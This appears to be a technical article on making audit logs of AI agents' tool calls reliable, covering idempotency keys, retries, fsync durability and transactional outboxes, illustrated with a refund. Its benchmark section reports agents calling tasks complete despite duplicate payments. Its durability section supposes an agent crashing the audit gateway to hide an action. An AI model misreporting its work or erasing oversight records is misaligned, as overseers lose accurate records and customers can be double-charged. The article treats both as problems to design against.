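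*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar record of each decision, but every component that enforces the decision then annotates the record to show whether the decision was carried out. In an append-only log, the annotation has to be a new entry that points to the old one, so it is effectively an outcome record.

### Operations, attempts and idempotency keys

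When the refund request times out, the gateway must decide whether to send it again. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) treats a retry as justified if an idempotency key guarantees that a repeat is harmless, or if there is proof that the original request did not execute. To apply that test, the gateway needs one identifier for the intended action and a separate one for each attempt.

An operation ID identifies one intended action, here the $120 refund on order 4417 for a damaged lamp. An attempt ID identifies one try at that action. If the gateway sends the request, times out and sends it again, there is one operation with two attempts. Each attempt has its own intent and outcome records, and all of these records carry the same operation ID.

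An idempotency key is a value sent with a request so that the receiver performs the request only once, even if it arrives several times. The gateway should derive the key from the operation ID so that every attempt carries the same key. A key based on the attempt ID would change with each attempt, and the payment service would treat a retry as a new refund. Google's *Request identification* recommends such caller-provided identifiers for safe retries and also mentions their use in auditing. If the payment service stores the key with the refund, an auditor can search for the same value in the audit log and the payment service's records.

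According to AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, a service that receives a repeated idempotency key should return the response it gave when the request first completed, even if the underlying state has since changed. An outcome record based on that response may therefore describe a refund paid an hour earlier. Whop's payment interface marks repeated responses with a header, which the gateway can copy into the outcome record.

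The limits of this protection differ between services. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that the service compares a repeated request's parameters with the original ones and returns an error if they differ. If the agent changes the amount to $125 but reuses the key, the refund correctly fails, because it is a different operation. Stripe can remove keys once they are at least 24 hours old, and it treats a request that reuses a removed key as new. Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of only 30 minutes.

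A retry can easily wait in a queue for more than 30 minutes. If a network outage delays the second attempt by an hour, the operation may take effect twice even though the retry carries the correct key. The gateway should record when it first sent the operation and stop automatic retries before the key expires.

### Why looking first is not always enough

Many tools accept no key. An alternative is to check with the payment service whether the refund exists and resend the request only if it doesn't. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested this approach with a benchmark called Limbo, which simulates six services (social media posts, billing, tickets, email, a database and software deployments) and keeps a hidden ledger of every effect. The agents worked through tasks such as billing several customers or announcing a release, while the benchmark injected faults at chosen calls.

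There were twelve kinds of fault. Some were plain, such as a rate limit or an outage that clearly prevented the action. Others were ambiguous: after an identical timeout, the request might have failed, succeeded, or still be on its way. The study covered nine models, among them GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 25,930 runs in total. In the main experiment, these were the shares of runs in which an effect occurred more often than it should have:

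| Fault | What the agent sees | Six stronger models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service acts, but its reply is lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| The service acts, but reports a server error | Error | 8% | 47% |
| The service acts 90 seconds after the request | Timeout | 56% | About 70% |
| The network delivers the request twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

The averages leave out the ninth model, GPT-4.1, which completed only 87% of its planned runs. The stronger models handle a lost reply almost perfectly because they check before they retry. The same check fails in the third row because the original request arrives after the agent has looked, found nothing, and sent the request again. Among the stronger models, the duplicate rate in these cases ranged from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7.

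Li proves that better checking cannot close this gap. Suppose that a refund request without a key times out. In one world, the request is lost for good. In another, the payment service will act on it after a delay *δ*. A refund may take up to *λ* to appear in the service's list of payments. Any agent that is certain to complete the refund within a time *T* in the first world must send another request, since the original is lost.

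If *δ* is longer than *T* + *λ*, the agent sees the same thing in both worlds before it resends, namely a timeout and then a list without the refund. It therefore resends in the second world too, the original request arrives afterwards, and the customer receives $240. The argument applies equally to people, programs and language models, because its only assumption is that the decision depends on what the agent can observe.

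An agent can decline to complete the task and report the outcome as unknown. Or, if the service guarantees that no request takes effect more than Δ after it is sent, the agent can wait for Δ + *λ* and then check. An empty list then proves that the refund did not happen. Li notes that few services document such a limit.

An empty list therefore doesn't prove that the refund failed. If the gateway checks after thirty seconds and writes "failed", the refund may still go through a minute later, making the log entry wrong. The gateway should record when it checked and that it found nothing, and leave the outcome as unknown until the limit has passed.

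Li also measured how waiting longer before checking affected reliability and run time. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a 60-second wait produced the right number of effects in 43% of runs, and a 120-second wait in 99%. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, a five-minute wait succeeded in 67% of runs. A one-hour wait raised this to 84%, and the average run took about 50 simulated minutes. The percentages depend on the distribution of delays Li chose, but any finite wait leaves some risk if the delay has no upper limit.

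### Tools with keys and tools without

A key handles a late request because the original and the retry both carry it. Whichever arrives first takes effect, and the service returns the stored result for the other. Li's proof of this assumes that the service performs the action for each key at most once and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The service must also still have the key stored, which Chargebee's 30-minute retention would not guarantee for a request delayed by two hours.

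In the original version of Limbo, only two of the eleven kinds of write that are unsafe to repeat accepted a key. Li then changed the tools so that every such write accepted one, and reran the tests with four models. The duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%, and the agents attached keys in 98% of the runs with a fault, although keys were optional. In the 432 cases where an agent resent a late request with its original key, the service never performed the request twice. The remaining late duplicates occurred when the first attempt had no key or when the agent made up a new one for the retry.

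With tools that accept no key, agents unexpectedly duplicated writes less often when they had no list to check. The rate was 13% of the relevant runs with no list, 28% with an up-to-date list and 31% with one that lagged behind. Without a list, the stronger models asked a human operator in 87% of cases, whereas models with a list trusted it. The simulated operator could see the true state and usually answered after 15 minutes, so a real support desk might do worse. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on a stale list for verification.

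If the tool accepts no key, no client can prevent the duplicates in the last row of the table. The network delivers one request twice, the service acts twice, and the agent receives an ordinary success message. The gateway would write one correct intent record and one outcome record marked "succeeded", even though the customer received two refunds. Li tested a reference policy that had access even to requests still in transit, and without keys it produced the correct number of effects in only 87% of runs. Almost all its remaining duplicates came from this double delivery.

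A few operations are safe to repeat without a key. In Limbo, a full refund is safe to repeat because the billing service rejects a second refund of the same charge. A partial refund, such as $120 on a $400 order, may not have this protection. If the first attempt at a full refund times out and the second returns an "already refunded" error, the refund probably succeeded, but a gateway that recorded only the last error would report that the refund had failed.

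Agents' own reports are a poor source for the outcome record. Of the 1,279 runs in the main experiment that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed in 90%, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. The tasks explicitly asked for each action to happen exactly once. When Li removed that instruction, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for the faults that checking can resolve, mostly among the weaker models.

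### Does checking before a retry help?

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a smaller experiment with more emphasis on checking. It tests a wrapper that checks the state of the outside system after an ambiguous error. The wrapper reports success if the intended change is present, and retries once with an idempotency key if it is absent. The baseline agent retried immediately, under instructions not to check or use keys.

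Both agents ran on one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, in a simulator with two tasks. In one they activated a customer's account and sent a single welcome message, and in the other they recorded an invoice. Timeouts occurred with a probability of 5%, 20% or 35%, depending on the fault level, alongside delayed reads, partial writes and conflicts. Each figure below is the share of 25 runs with a repeated effect:

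| Fault level | Account, retry only | Account, with wrapper | Invoice, retry only | Invoice, with wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| Medium | 44% | 16% | 52% | 16% |
| High | 72% | 20% | 76% | 20% |

The wrapper reduced duplicates at every fault level. With so few runs, two of the six reductions just miss statistical significance at the usual 5% level, although the paper's summary reports a significant effect in all settings. At the highest fault level, the wrapper raised success on the account task from 64% to 100%, but 20% of those successful runs still contained a repeated effect.

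Mansoor and colleagues then tested the parts of the wrapper in a separate set of runs on the account task. The retry-only agent succeeded in about 58% of runs and repeated an effect in 42%. An agent that checked but never retried succeeded in 80% and repeated an effect in 20%. The full wrapper, which checked and then retried if necessary, succeeded in 72% and repeated an effect in 28%. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from checking and that each retry creates another chance of a duplicate.

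Li reproduced this check-then-retry wrapper, without its keys, and found that it made almost no difference to strong models. Claude Opus 5.5 got the number of effects right in 77% of faulty runs both with and without it. The two results are compatible because their baselines differ. Mansoor and colleagues compared checking with an agent told not to check, while Li's models mostly checked without being told to. Li's faults also included requests that take effect after the check, which no check can detect.

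Both experiments support the advice that a gateway should turn off blind automatic retries or record each one as a separate attempt. Li added a layer that silently resent failed requests up to three times, as many client libraries do, and the share of runs with the right number of effects fell from 72% to 50%. Such a layer also makes the audit log inaccurate, because the gateway records one attempt while the library makes several.

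### What the gateway should do after a timeout

For the refund on order 4417, the results suggest the following procedure:

1. The gateway writes an outcome record marked "unknown", with the time and the reason it stopped waiting.
2. If the payment service accepts keys and still remembers this one, the gateway writes a new intent record for a second attempt and resends the request with the same key. If the store does not confirm the intent record, the gateway does not resend.
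3. If the service accepts no key but documents a limit on delayed requests, the gateway waits for that limit plus the lag of the payment list, then looks. If the refund is there, it records a success. If not, it records a failure and may start a new attempt.
4. If neither condition holds, the gateway does not resend. It passes the case to a person and leaves the outcome as unknown until someone settles it.

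The gateway should create and store the key itself, so that the audit trail doesn't depend on which model the shop uses or how a tool description is worded. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt labeled a second, unnecessary key "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". Two stronger models chose correctly every time.

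The gateway's message to the model also affects the result. Li's own protective layer told the model that an outcome was unknown and that the layer would check before any identical retry. With this message, GPT-6 Sol asked a human for help in 3% of the runs with late requests instead of 12%, and its duplicates in those runs rose from 50% to 71%. The model relied on the check, which could not detect a request still in transit. A better message would say that the refund may have gone through, that the gateway is handling it under a given operation ID, and that the agent should not request it again.

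An agent may still send a new tool call for $120 on the same order. The gateway cannot tell from the arguments whether this is a retry or a second refund, and a key computed from those arguments would be the same in both cases. While the first outcome is unknown, it is safest to hold the new call and ask the agent, or a person, which operation it belongs to.

### Two refunds, two records

Sometimes the second refund is genuine, as when the customer received two damaged lamps worth $120 each. Amazon's engineers met the same problem with rented servers. In a passage that a reader copied to the annotation site Hypothesis, they note that a caller who repeats a request may want two identical machines. They solve this by having the caller, who knows what was intended, choose an identifier. AWS's *New Amazon Builders’ Library Article* (2021) names Malcolm Featonby, a principal engineer at the company,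 as the author of its article on making retries safe.

In other cases the second refund is a mistake, for example because a retry went out without a key. The money has still left the shop's account twice, and the log has to show that. The payment service normally gives each refund a number of its own, which the gateway should copy into the outcome record. An accountant can then count refund numbers instead of attempts:

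| What happened | Operations | Attempts | Refund numbers | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gateway retried, and the service recognised the key | One | Two | One | $120 |
| The gateway retried without a key, and both requests took effect | One | Two | Two | $240 |
| The customer was owed for two lamps | Two | Two | Two | $240 |

Merging log records that have the same order and amount would turn the last two rows into a single $120 refund. This would hide the shop's mistake in one case and a legitimate payment in the other. Two copies of one audit event are different because they describe the same refund and have the same identifiers.

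Correcting the mistake does not remove it from the record either. Li's benchmark counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer was charged twice. If the shop recovers the extra $120, the recovery is a third effect with its own intent and outcome records, and both refunds stay in the log.

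## Durability: when a record counts as written

A fail-closed gateway pays the $120 refund on order 4417 once the audit store confirms the intent record. If the store confirms the record while holding it only in memory, and the power fails a second later, the log has no record of the paid refund, even though the gateway followed its rule.

A record passes through several places before it is safe. The program builds it in memory, often in a buffer that collects several records because handing them over one at a time is slow. A flush passes the buffer's contents to the operating system. The operating system usually holds the data in an area of main memory called the page cache, reports success, and writes the data to disk later. A program that needs the data on disk immediately calls fsync, which writes the file's waiting data to the disk, makes the disk empty its internal cache, and returns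 only when both steps have finished.

| Where the record is when the store confirms it | Process crash | Power loss or operating system crash | Loss of the disk | Loss of the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program's buffer | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| The page cache | Survives | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| The disk, after a successful fsync | Survives | Survives | Lost | Lost |
| Also on a second machine's disk, same site | Survives | Survives | Survives | Lost |
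| Also on a disk at a second site | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |

The batch mode of Kubernetes belongs in the first row. Moving from the first row to the second adds little overhead and is often enough for ordinary software. In *AOF write+fsync in a different thread*, Sanfilippo makes this case for Redis, the in-memory database he wrote. He explains that the operating system will still write its buffer to the file after Redis crashes, so only a power failure or an operating system crash can lose the data.

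The word "flush" can be confusing here, because database manuals often use it for writing to the disk itself. *fsync() after open() is an elaborate no-op* (despairlabs, 2025) explains that a successful fsync call guarantees durability only for data written through the same open file handle. An audit sink should therefore call fsync on the handle it wrote with, rather than reopen the file.

### What three sinks do

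In codex_runtime, an agent runtime library written in Rust, the code in *sink.rs* appends each event to a file as one line of JSON (the JSONL format). A developer can make it flush after every event or after every N events, and the default is 64. According to a comment in the code, batching can leave up to N − 1 events buffered in the process.

Suppose a gateway sends one audit record per tool call to a sink that works as this comment describes, and treats each successful return as confirmation. After 63 calls, the buffer holds 63 records and the file holds none. If the process crashes then, the records of all 63 actions are lost. At the shop's 2,000 calls a day, that is about 45 minutes of work. A crash at a random moment would lose about half as many records on average. The count also doesn't limit how long a record waits, so on a quiet night the record of a refund could sit in memory for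 hours.

codex_runtime itself would probably lose less, because of the library it uses for files. In Tokio's *file.rs*, each write starts at once on a background thread, and the next write waits for it to finish. A process crash should therefore destroy at most the newest record, and 63 is an upper bound.

The background thread can also make a fail-closed gateway block the wrong action. Suppose the disk is full when the gateway records refund A. The write call returns success before the background thread hits the error, so the gateway pays A. The error comes back when the gateway tries to record refund B, so the gateway refuses B. Neither refund is recorded, and the gateway has blocked B instead of A. Flushing after every event prevents this because the flush waits for the write and returns any error.

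Neither setting protects against a power failure, because the sink never calls fsync. According to Tokio's documentation, flushed data may still be in the operating system's memory. However, codex_runtime describes the sink as an optional hook for saving or exporting events, not as an audit log.

loong_kernel's *audit.rs* does. It locks the journal file for each write, appends the record, and returns an error if the write fails. Rust's standard file type has no buffer of its own, so the record reaches the operating system before the call returns, and a process crash cannot destroy it. But the function that records events does not call fsync either. The only fsync in the file is in a repair function that rewrites older journals. After a power failure, the newest records may be missing even though the gateway received confirmation for each of them.

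The same source file has a probe that checks whether the journal is ready for use by opening, locking and unlocking it. The probe writes nothing, so it can succeed on a full disk. Appending a small test record and syncing it would be a better check. The lock also has no time limit, so another process that holds it can stall every audit write, much as a hanging device stalls Vault.

loong_kernel offers two other sinks behind the same interface, one that keeps events in memory and one that discards them. All of them return the same success value. A gateway that waits for this value is fail-closed or fail-open depending on a configuration choice it cannot see.

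For comparison, arbiter_audit's *sink.rs* flushes after each record, calls `sync_all` (Rust's name for fsync), and returns any error to the caller. The stronger guarantee takes one extra line of code, but it applies only if the operator sets a file path. By default, records go to standard output with no fsync.

### The cost of syncing, and group commit

Developers leave fsync out mainly because it is slow. If one fsync takes 5 milliseconds, compared with 0.01 milliseconds to hand a record to the page cache, a sink that syncs each record separately can store at most 200 records a second. Both timings are assumptions, and real disks vary widely. The documentation for NATS, a messaging system, reports a similar throughput of a few hundred messages a second with an fsync after each one.

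The shop is far below this limit. Its 2,000 calls a day produce 4,000 intent and outcome records, which need 20 seconds of syncing in total. An extra 5 milliseconds is negligible for an agent that waits several seconds for its model's next step.

A gateway that serves thousands of agents might receive 1,000 records a second, and separate syncs could not keep up. Group commit solves this by letting records share a sync:

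1. The sink starts an fsync for the records it has already written.
2. During those 5 milliseconds, about five new records arrive. The sink holds their confirmations back.
3. When the first fsync returns, the sink writes the five records and calls fsync once for all of them.
4. If that call succeeds, the sink confirms all five, and the gateway lets the five actions run.

Each record waits 5 to 10 milliseconds, 7.5 on average, and the disk still performs only 200 syncs a second. At 10,000 records a second, each group would hold about 50 records and the wait would stay roughly the same, as long as the disk could write data that fast.

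Group commit resembles codex_runtime's batches of 64, but the sink confirms nothing until the data is safe, so a crash cannot destroy a confirmed record. An old version of Redis' *src/aof.c* works the same way, gathering pending writes in memory and writing them out together before it replies to any client. But if the shared fsync fails, the sink has to refuse every action in the group.

### When fsync itself fails

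It is unsafe to retry an fsync that has failed, for example because the disk could not write one block. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, did this for years, and a user lost data as a result.

For *Can Applications Recover from fsync Failures?* (2020), Rebello, Patel and colleagues made single disk writes fail on three Linux file systems (ext4, XFS and Btrfs) and examined the state afterwards. All three marked the data in the page cache as already written, so a second fsync had nothing to write and returned success, although the data had never reached the disk.

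On ext4 and XFS, the page cache also kept the new data for a while. A sink that read its record back would find it, but the record would disappear once the operating system reclaimed the memory or the machine restarted. Reading a record back therefore can't replace a successful fsync. In an ext4 mode that writes file data to a journal first, the first fsync succeeded and only the next one reported the failure, by which time a gateway would have paid the refund.

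Rebello and colleagues then tested five databases: Redis 5.0.7, LMDB 0.9.24, LevelDB 1.22, SQLite 3.30.1 and PostgreSQL 12.0. Redis did not check the result of fsync, so it reported success even when fsync failed. The other four could, in some configurations, report that a write had failed when it later turned out to have succeeded. For an audit log, this second error is milder because it leaves an intent record for an action that the gateway refused. Several of the databases could also lose or corrupt data, and Rebello and colleagues concluded that no application's strategy was sufficient. The database tests ran on an emulated file system and inserted or updated a single entry, so they show which errors can occur but not how often.

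Some of the repairs predate the study. In November 2018, PostgreSQL's developers committed a change that makes the database stop when an fsync fails and rebuild its state from its log (Ringer, 2018, *PANIC on fsync failure*). Lai (2018) reported that MySQL's storage engine kept retrying after an I/O error, and MySQL fixed this in versions 5.7.23 and 8.0.12. Fenstermacher (2025), in *Bug #117328 Innodb FATAL [MY-013622] fsync() returned EIO with [MY-013183] Assertion failure*, posted a crash log that shows version 8.0.32 aborting at the first such error, as intended.

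Linux has changed less. According to the PostgreSQL wiki's *Fsync Errors*, kernels from 4.16 on report a write error even if the program has closed and reopened the file since the error occurred, but they report it only once and still discard the data. A message in the PostgreSQL developers' discussion *Postgres, fsync, and OSs (specifically linux)* defends discarding the data on the grounds that plain retries rarely succeed by that stage and that keeping all the unwritten data could let a disk fault cause a memory shortage. FreeBSD keeps the data and tries again. On the OpenZFS file system, fsync waits, possibly forever, instead of failing. Norris (2024), in *Why fsync() on OpenZFS can’t fail, and what happens when it does*, describes rare cases in which it eventually returned success even though the data was not on disk.

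The same mistake is possible one level higher. In Tokio's source, a flush after a failed flush returns success because no write is in progress. A Tokio bug report describes data loss from this kind of retry on a full disk.

After a failed fsync, an audit sink should therefore treat every record written since the last successful fsync as not stored. It should refuse the actions waiting on those records, raise an alert, and write the records again to a new file, preferably on another disk, instead of retrying fsync. This may duplicate some records. A gateway that commits its records to a local database table depends on fsync in the same way, because the database has to call it.

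### Copies on other machines

Some systems skip the fsync and rely on copies, assuming that several machines will not fail together. In *NATS 2.12.1*, Kingsbury (2025) found that JetStream, a NATS subsystem that stores messages on several servers, acknowledged messages immediately but by default called fsync only every two minutes. When he simulated a power failure across the cluster, JetStream lost 131,418 of 930,005 messages, about 14%.

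Even if power rarely fails in several places at once, Kingsbury shows that a single failure can be enough to lose a stored record. For example, three servers, A, B and C, might count a record as stored once two of them have it. A and B hold the refund record in memory, and C has not received it yet. B loses power and restarts without the record. If A is now slow or unreachable, B and C form a majority and carry on as though the store had never accepted the record. In Kingsbury's tests, a single simulated operating system crash combined with paused processes lost acknowledged messages, and afterwards different servers returned different sets of messages.

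NATS has since documented the risk. Synadia, the company behind NATS, describes the sync interval as a trade-off between speed and durability, and says people generally treat it as the upper limit on how much recent data a power loss could destroy. A two-minute interval is reasonable for sensor readings but long for audit records, especially if an agent can restart the servers.

Jepsen's *MariaDB Galera Cluster 12.1.2* (2026) found a similar weakness in a replicated database, which, with the recommended settings, confirmed transactions before they were on disk and lost some when servers crashed in quick succession. According to a ticket in MariaDB's *Galera* issue list, flushing at every commit made such losses much rarer, but they still occurred when process crashes coincided with network faults. Copies protect against the loss of a disk, which fsync cannot, but each machine should sync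 its copy before that copy counts towards the confirmation. The wait then includes a network round trip of perhaps 1 millisecond within a site and 40 milliseconds between distant sites (also assumed figures).

### Torn records

A crash or a full disk can interrupt a write and leave the last line of a JSONL file incomplete, or torn. If the sink confirms a record only after syncing the whole line, it never confirmed the torn line, so no action relied on it. If the torn line is an outcome record, the action did run, but its intent record is already synced and shows the action as an open item.

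Recovery can therefore be simple. The sink reads the file up to the last complete line, copies the fragment after it to a separate file for investigators, removes the fragment from the log, and records the repair in the log. A checksum on each line helps detect damage, because damaged text can still be valid JSON.

loong_kernel does not recover in this way. On opening the journal it reads the last line, and if that line is torn, it returns an error. The repair function stops at the same line. An operator must cut the fragment off by hand before the sink can start, and a fail-closed gateway would refuse all its calls until then. A user's post on The Things Network's forum, *TTS Docker stack crash-looping after disk full*, describes such an outage in Redis. A full disk left a corrupt write in the log, Redis refused to start, and everything that depended on it went down until the user ran a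 tool that truncated the file.

A failed write can do more damage if the process keeps running. If the disk fills up halfway through a record and someone then frees space, loong_kernel appends the next record directly to the fragment. The two form one unreadable line, even though the sink confirmed the second record. arbiter_audit has a related weakness because it writes the record and its line break separately. After any failed write, a sink should truncate the file to the last complete line before it accepts another record.

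If recovery finds an unreadable line in the middle of the log, the sink should preserve the file and leave the decision to a person, because cutting the file at that point would delete every good record after it. The line may come from tampering or from a failed disk write, which Rebello and colleagues found can leave a block of old content between newer records on ext4 and XFS. If someone has shortened the log at a line break, there is no torn line, so detecting the change takes a signature or a similar check.

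### Matching the confirmation to the harm

The number of records that a power failure can destroy is roughly the rate of new records multiplied by the time since the last sync. Google Cloud offers three settings for its Redis service: sync at every write, sync once a second, or leave the timing to Linux, which normally writes the data out about every 30 seconds. The last setting puts about one call at risk at the shop's average of one call every 43 seconds, and 3,000 at a rate of 100 calls a second.

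These averages assume that failures come at random. An agent with a shell may be able to crash the gateway's process or restart the machine, and could do so just after the action it wants to hide. A record should therefore survive any failure that the action itself, or the agent that requested it, could cause. The harm that an unrecorded action could do then sets how much further to go:

| Action | The gateway waits until the record is |
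|---|---|
| Looking up public product data | In the page cache |
| Refunding $120, or reading a customer's personal data | On disk, after a successful fsync |
| Restarting servers, deleting disks, or making a very large payment | Also on the disk of a second machine that the agent cannot control |
| Changing the network or power supply of a whole site | Also on disk at a second site |

Intent records need the stronger confirmation. The gateway can let the outcome record of the $120 refund wait for the next sync, because if that record is lost, the intent record with no matching outcome would still lead someone to check the payment. The gateway should not delay the outcome record if the tool leaves no evidence to check later.

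## The outbox: delivering audit events at least once

A gateway that waits for an audit store on another machine cannot pay refunds while that store is down. It can avoid this by saving the intent record in its own database before paying the refund, and having a separate process, the relay, send the record to the audit store. This is called a transactional outbox. The outbox is a table in the local database that holds events waiting to be sent.

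In two-phase commit, a coordinator gets both systems ready and then has both apply their changes. Richardson (2025), in *Pattern: Transactional outbox*, explains that the database or the receiving system may not support this protocol, and that even if both do, it ties the sender to the receiver. For an audit log, that would mean refunds again stop whenever the store is down.

With an outbox, the refund on order 4417 goes like this:

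1. The gateway checks the tool call against the policy and opens a transaction in its own database.
2. In that transaction, it saves the operation ID, the idempotency key and the state "authorised", and inserts the intent record into the outbox.
3. It commits the transaction. If the commit fails, the gateway refuses the call.
4. It sends the refund request to the payment service.
5. When the reply arrives, a second transaction changes the state to "succeeded" and inserts the outcome record.

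A few seconds later, the outbox might contain these rows:

| Row | Event ID | Event | Committed | Sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 811 | a7f1 | Intent: refund $120 on order 4417 | 14:02:07 | 14:02:08 |
| 812 | c093 | Intent: read customer's address for order 4420 | 14:02:09 | 14:02:10 |
| 813 | 5be2 | Outcome: refund on order 4417 succeeded | 14:02:10 | |

The relay repeats a short loop:

1. It reads the oldest rows whose "sent" column is empty, up to 100 at a time.
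2. It sends each event to the audit store with its event ID, which never changes.
3. When the store confirms that it has saved an event, the relay fills in the "sent" column.
4. If the store returns an error, or ten seconds pass without a confirmation, the relay leaves the row as it is and tries again later.

This gives at-least-once delivery: every event eventually arrives, and some arrive more than once. The guarantee holds only if the local database survives, the relay keeps running and the store comes back after an outage.

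### What the action waits for

The refund now waits only for the local commit, including its fsync. In the earlier example, a store with 99.9% availability blocked the gateway for up to 8.76 hours a year. With an outbox, the same outages only delay delivering records. The gateway still stops when its own database is down, but it needs that database for its idempotency keys anyway. morling.dev's *Revisiting the Outbox Pattern* points out that the relay can retry without affecting the callers.

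In exchange, the fail-closed rule now guarantees only a local record. Until the relay delivers an event, the only copy may be on the gateway's machine, where a disk failure or an intruder can destroy it. Before an action that needs its record on a second machine, such as deleting disks, the gateway should wait until the relay has marked the intent record as sent.

The audit store also lags behind the gateway. An accountant who searches it at 14:02:10 finds the intent to refund order 4417 but no outcome. Readers can draw conclusions from a missing event only for the period before the oldest unsent row, so the shop should display that row's time next to the results of any log search.

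### Sending first or marking first

The relay makes two changes in two systems, just as the gateway did with the payment and its record. It has to choose which comes first:

| When the relay crashes | Copies in the store if it sends, then marks | Copies in the store if it marks, then sends |
|---|---|---|
| Before either step | One, after a restart | One, after a restart |
| After marking, before sending | Cannot happen | None |
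| During sending, and the request gets lost | One, after a restart | None |
| After the store saves the event, before the relay learns of it | Two | One |
| After both steps | One | One |

Sending an event before marking it as sent can produce duplicates, but marking it first can lose the event. The programming site Baeldung recommends sending first because a repeated event is better than a lost one. This is clearly right for audit events, because an event marked as sent but never delivered is missing from the store, and the outbox does not show the loss.

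Relays can still send duplicates after a crash, even with database locks. The relay in WorkOS's guide locks the rows it reads, and other relays skip locked rows, so two running relays never send the same row at the same time. But if a relay dies partway through a batch, the database releases its locks, and the next relay resends any rows that the first had sent but not marked as sent. If the relay marks a batch of 100 rows only at the end, one crash can produce up to 100 duplicates. The guide's claim that another process takes over "without double-processing" is therefore too strong. The guide's next step is to give each row a stable key, which lets the receiver recognise duplicates.

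arc42's *Transactional Outbox* proposes a test that kills the service between the commit and the send, and expects no lost events, and none for changes that rolled back, in 1,000 runs. A clean result would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence. The team should also kill the relay between sending and marking, where the correct result is a duplicate.

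### Why retries without loss mean possible repeats

Duplicates can occur even without a crash. If the relay receives no confirmation within ten seconds, it cannot tell whether the request or the reply was lost, just as the gateway cannot after a payment timeout. Resending creates a duplicate if only the confirmation was lost, but giving up loses the event if the request never arrived.

A longer timeout helps with slow replies but not with lost ones. The relay could query the store for the event, but the original request may still be on its way and arrive after the store has answered, as happened with delayed requests in Li's experiments. A sender that must never lose an event will therefore sometimes repeat one, and each repeated delivery is called a replay.

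How many replays to expect depends on how often confirmations go missing. Suppose that in 0.1% of attempts the store saves the event but its confirmation gets lost, and that all other attempts succeed. Out of a million first attempts, 1,000 go unconfirmed, so the relay sends those events again and the store gains 1,000 extra copies. One of those second attempts also goes unconfirmed, which adds one more. In general, if a fraction *p* of attempts ends this way, the expected number of extra copies per event is

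*p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = *p* / (1 − *p*).

For *p* = 0.001 this is about 0.001001, or 1,001 extra copies per million events. If another 1% of attempts never reach the store, the figure rises only to 1,011.

The shop writes 4,000 intent and outcome records a day, so it would take 250 days to reach a million and would see about four duplicates a day. The duplicates would arrive unevenly because lost confirmations tend to cluster. If an overloaded store saves each event but takes twelve seconds to confirm it, a relay with a ten-second timeout counts every attempt as a failure. If the relay retries once a minute, the store will have 60 copies of a single event after an hour.

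Official audit feeds can also deliver the same event more than once. A troubleshooting guide from Splunk, a maker of log-search software, attributes duplicate records from Microsoft's Office 365 activity feed to an at-least-once message system behind it.

### What the local transaction cannot include

The gateway can commit the intent record and changes to its own state in one transaction, but that transaction can't include the payment. This problem doesn't arise for the deletion in WorkOS's example, because the document and its audit event share a database.

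This changes which of the four failures remain:

| Failure | Deleting a document in the same database | Refunding order 4417 through an outside service |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | Prevented, if the code writes the event | The intent record exists before the payment, but the outcome record may be missing |
| Phantom | Prevented, since a rollback also removes the event | Possible, if the gateway writes "succeeded" without a definite reply |
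| Duplicate | Possible in the log | Possible in the log, and separately in the payments |
| Unknown outcome | Usually brief, since the gateway can check its own database | Possible, and may need the payment service's evidence |

The last entry for the document covers the case where the gateway's connection to its database breaks during the commit, leaving the gateway unsure whether the transaction took effect. It should reconnect and look up the operation ID. For a refund, it must do this before it pays anything.

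An outbox also cannot deliver an event that a developer forgot to write, which Richardson lists as a drawback, or record a tool call that bypasses the gateway.

The gateway could put the refund request itself in an outbox, and a second relay would deliver it to the payment service. A crash just after the commit would then delay the refund instead of leaving it unsent. But this relay also delivers at least once, so the design is safe only if the payment service still has the idempotency key on record when a repeat arrives.

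### Reading the outbox

The simplest relay polls the table, querying it at regular intervals. Polling once a second adds half a second of delay on average and makes 86,400 small queries a day, which an ordinary database can handle easily.

Relays commonly track the highest row number they have sent and poll for rows above it, which can lose events. Databases usually assign row numbers when a row is inserted, not when the transaction commits. Suppose two copies of the gateway insert rows 820 and 821, and row 821 commits first. If the relay sends 821 before 820 commits, it will never send 820. WorkOS's query avoids this by selecting rows that have no delivery time, whatever their number.

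The other approach is to read the log in which the database records its changes. Richardson's *Pattern: Transaction log tailing* lists the sources for several databases, such as the binlog in MySQL and the write-ahead log in PostgreSQL. Tools such as Debezium can read these logs. arc42 notes that this approach reduces the query load and the delay but ties the relay to the database's replication protocol. Reading the log doesn't prevent duplicates either, since the relay can crash after sending an event and before saving its place. With PostgreSQL, a stalled reader can also fill the disk, because by default the database keeps every part of the log that the reader hasn't yet confirmed. Polling is enough for the shop.

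Busy systems also need to watch the size of the outbox table. Waldron warns in *The Transactional Outbox Pattern* that an outbox may receive an insert for every database write and that some databases handle frequent deletions badly, so he suggests marking rows instead of deleting them. Keeping sent rows for a few weeks also lets an audit system's relay resend events that the store confirmed but later lost.

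### Order, and events that always fail

The outcome record for order 4417 can reach the store before the intent record. This can happen if the relay's first attempt to send the intent times out and the relay moves on to the next row, or if two relays work in parallel. arc42 recommends a partition key, a value shared by related events so that they go through the same channel in order. The operation ID would work as the key here. The relay would then hold back the outcome until the store had confirmed the intent, but keep sending events about other operations.

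If the outbox enforced a single order across all operations, one event that the store refuses would hold up every event behind it. Auditors rarely need the order of arrival. If each record carries its operation ID and a sequence number from the gateway, the auditor can sort the records later, and the store can accept an outcome before its intent arrives.

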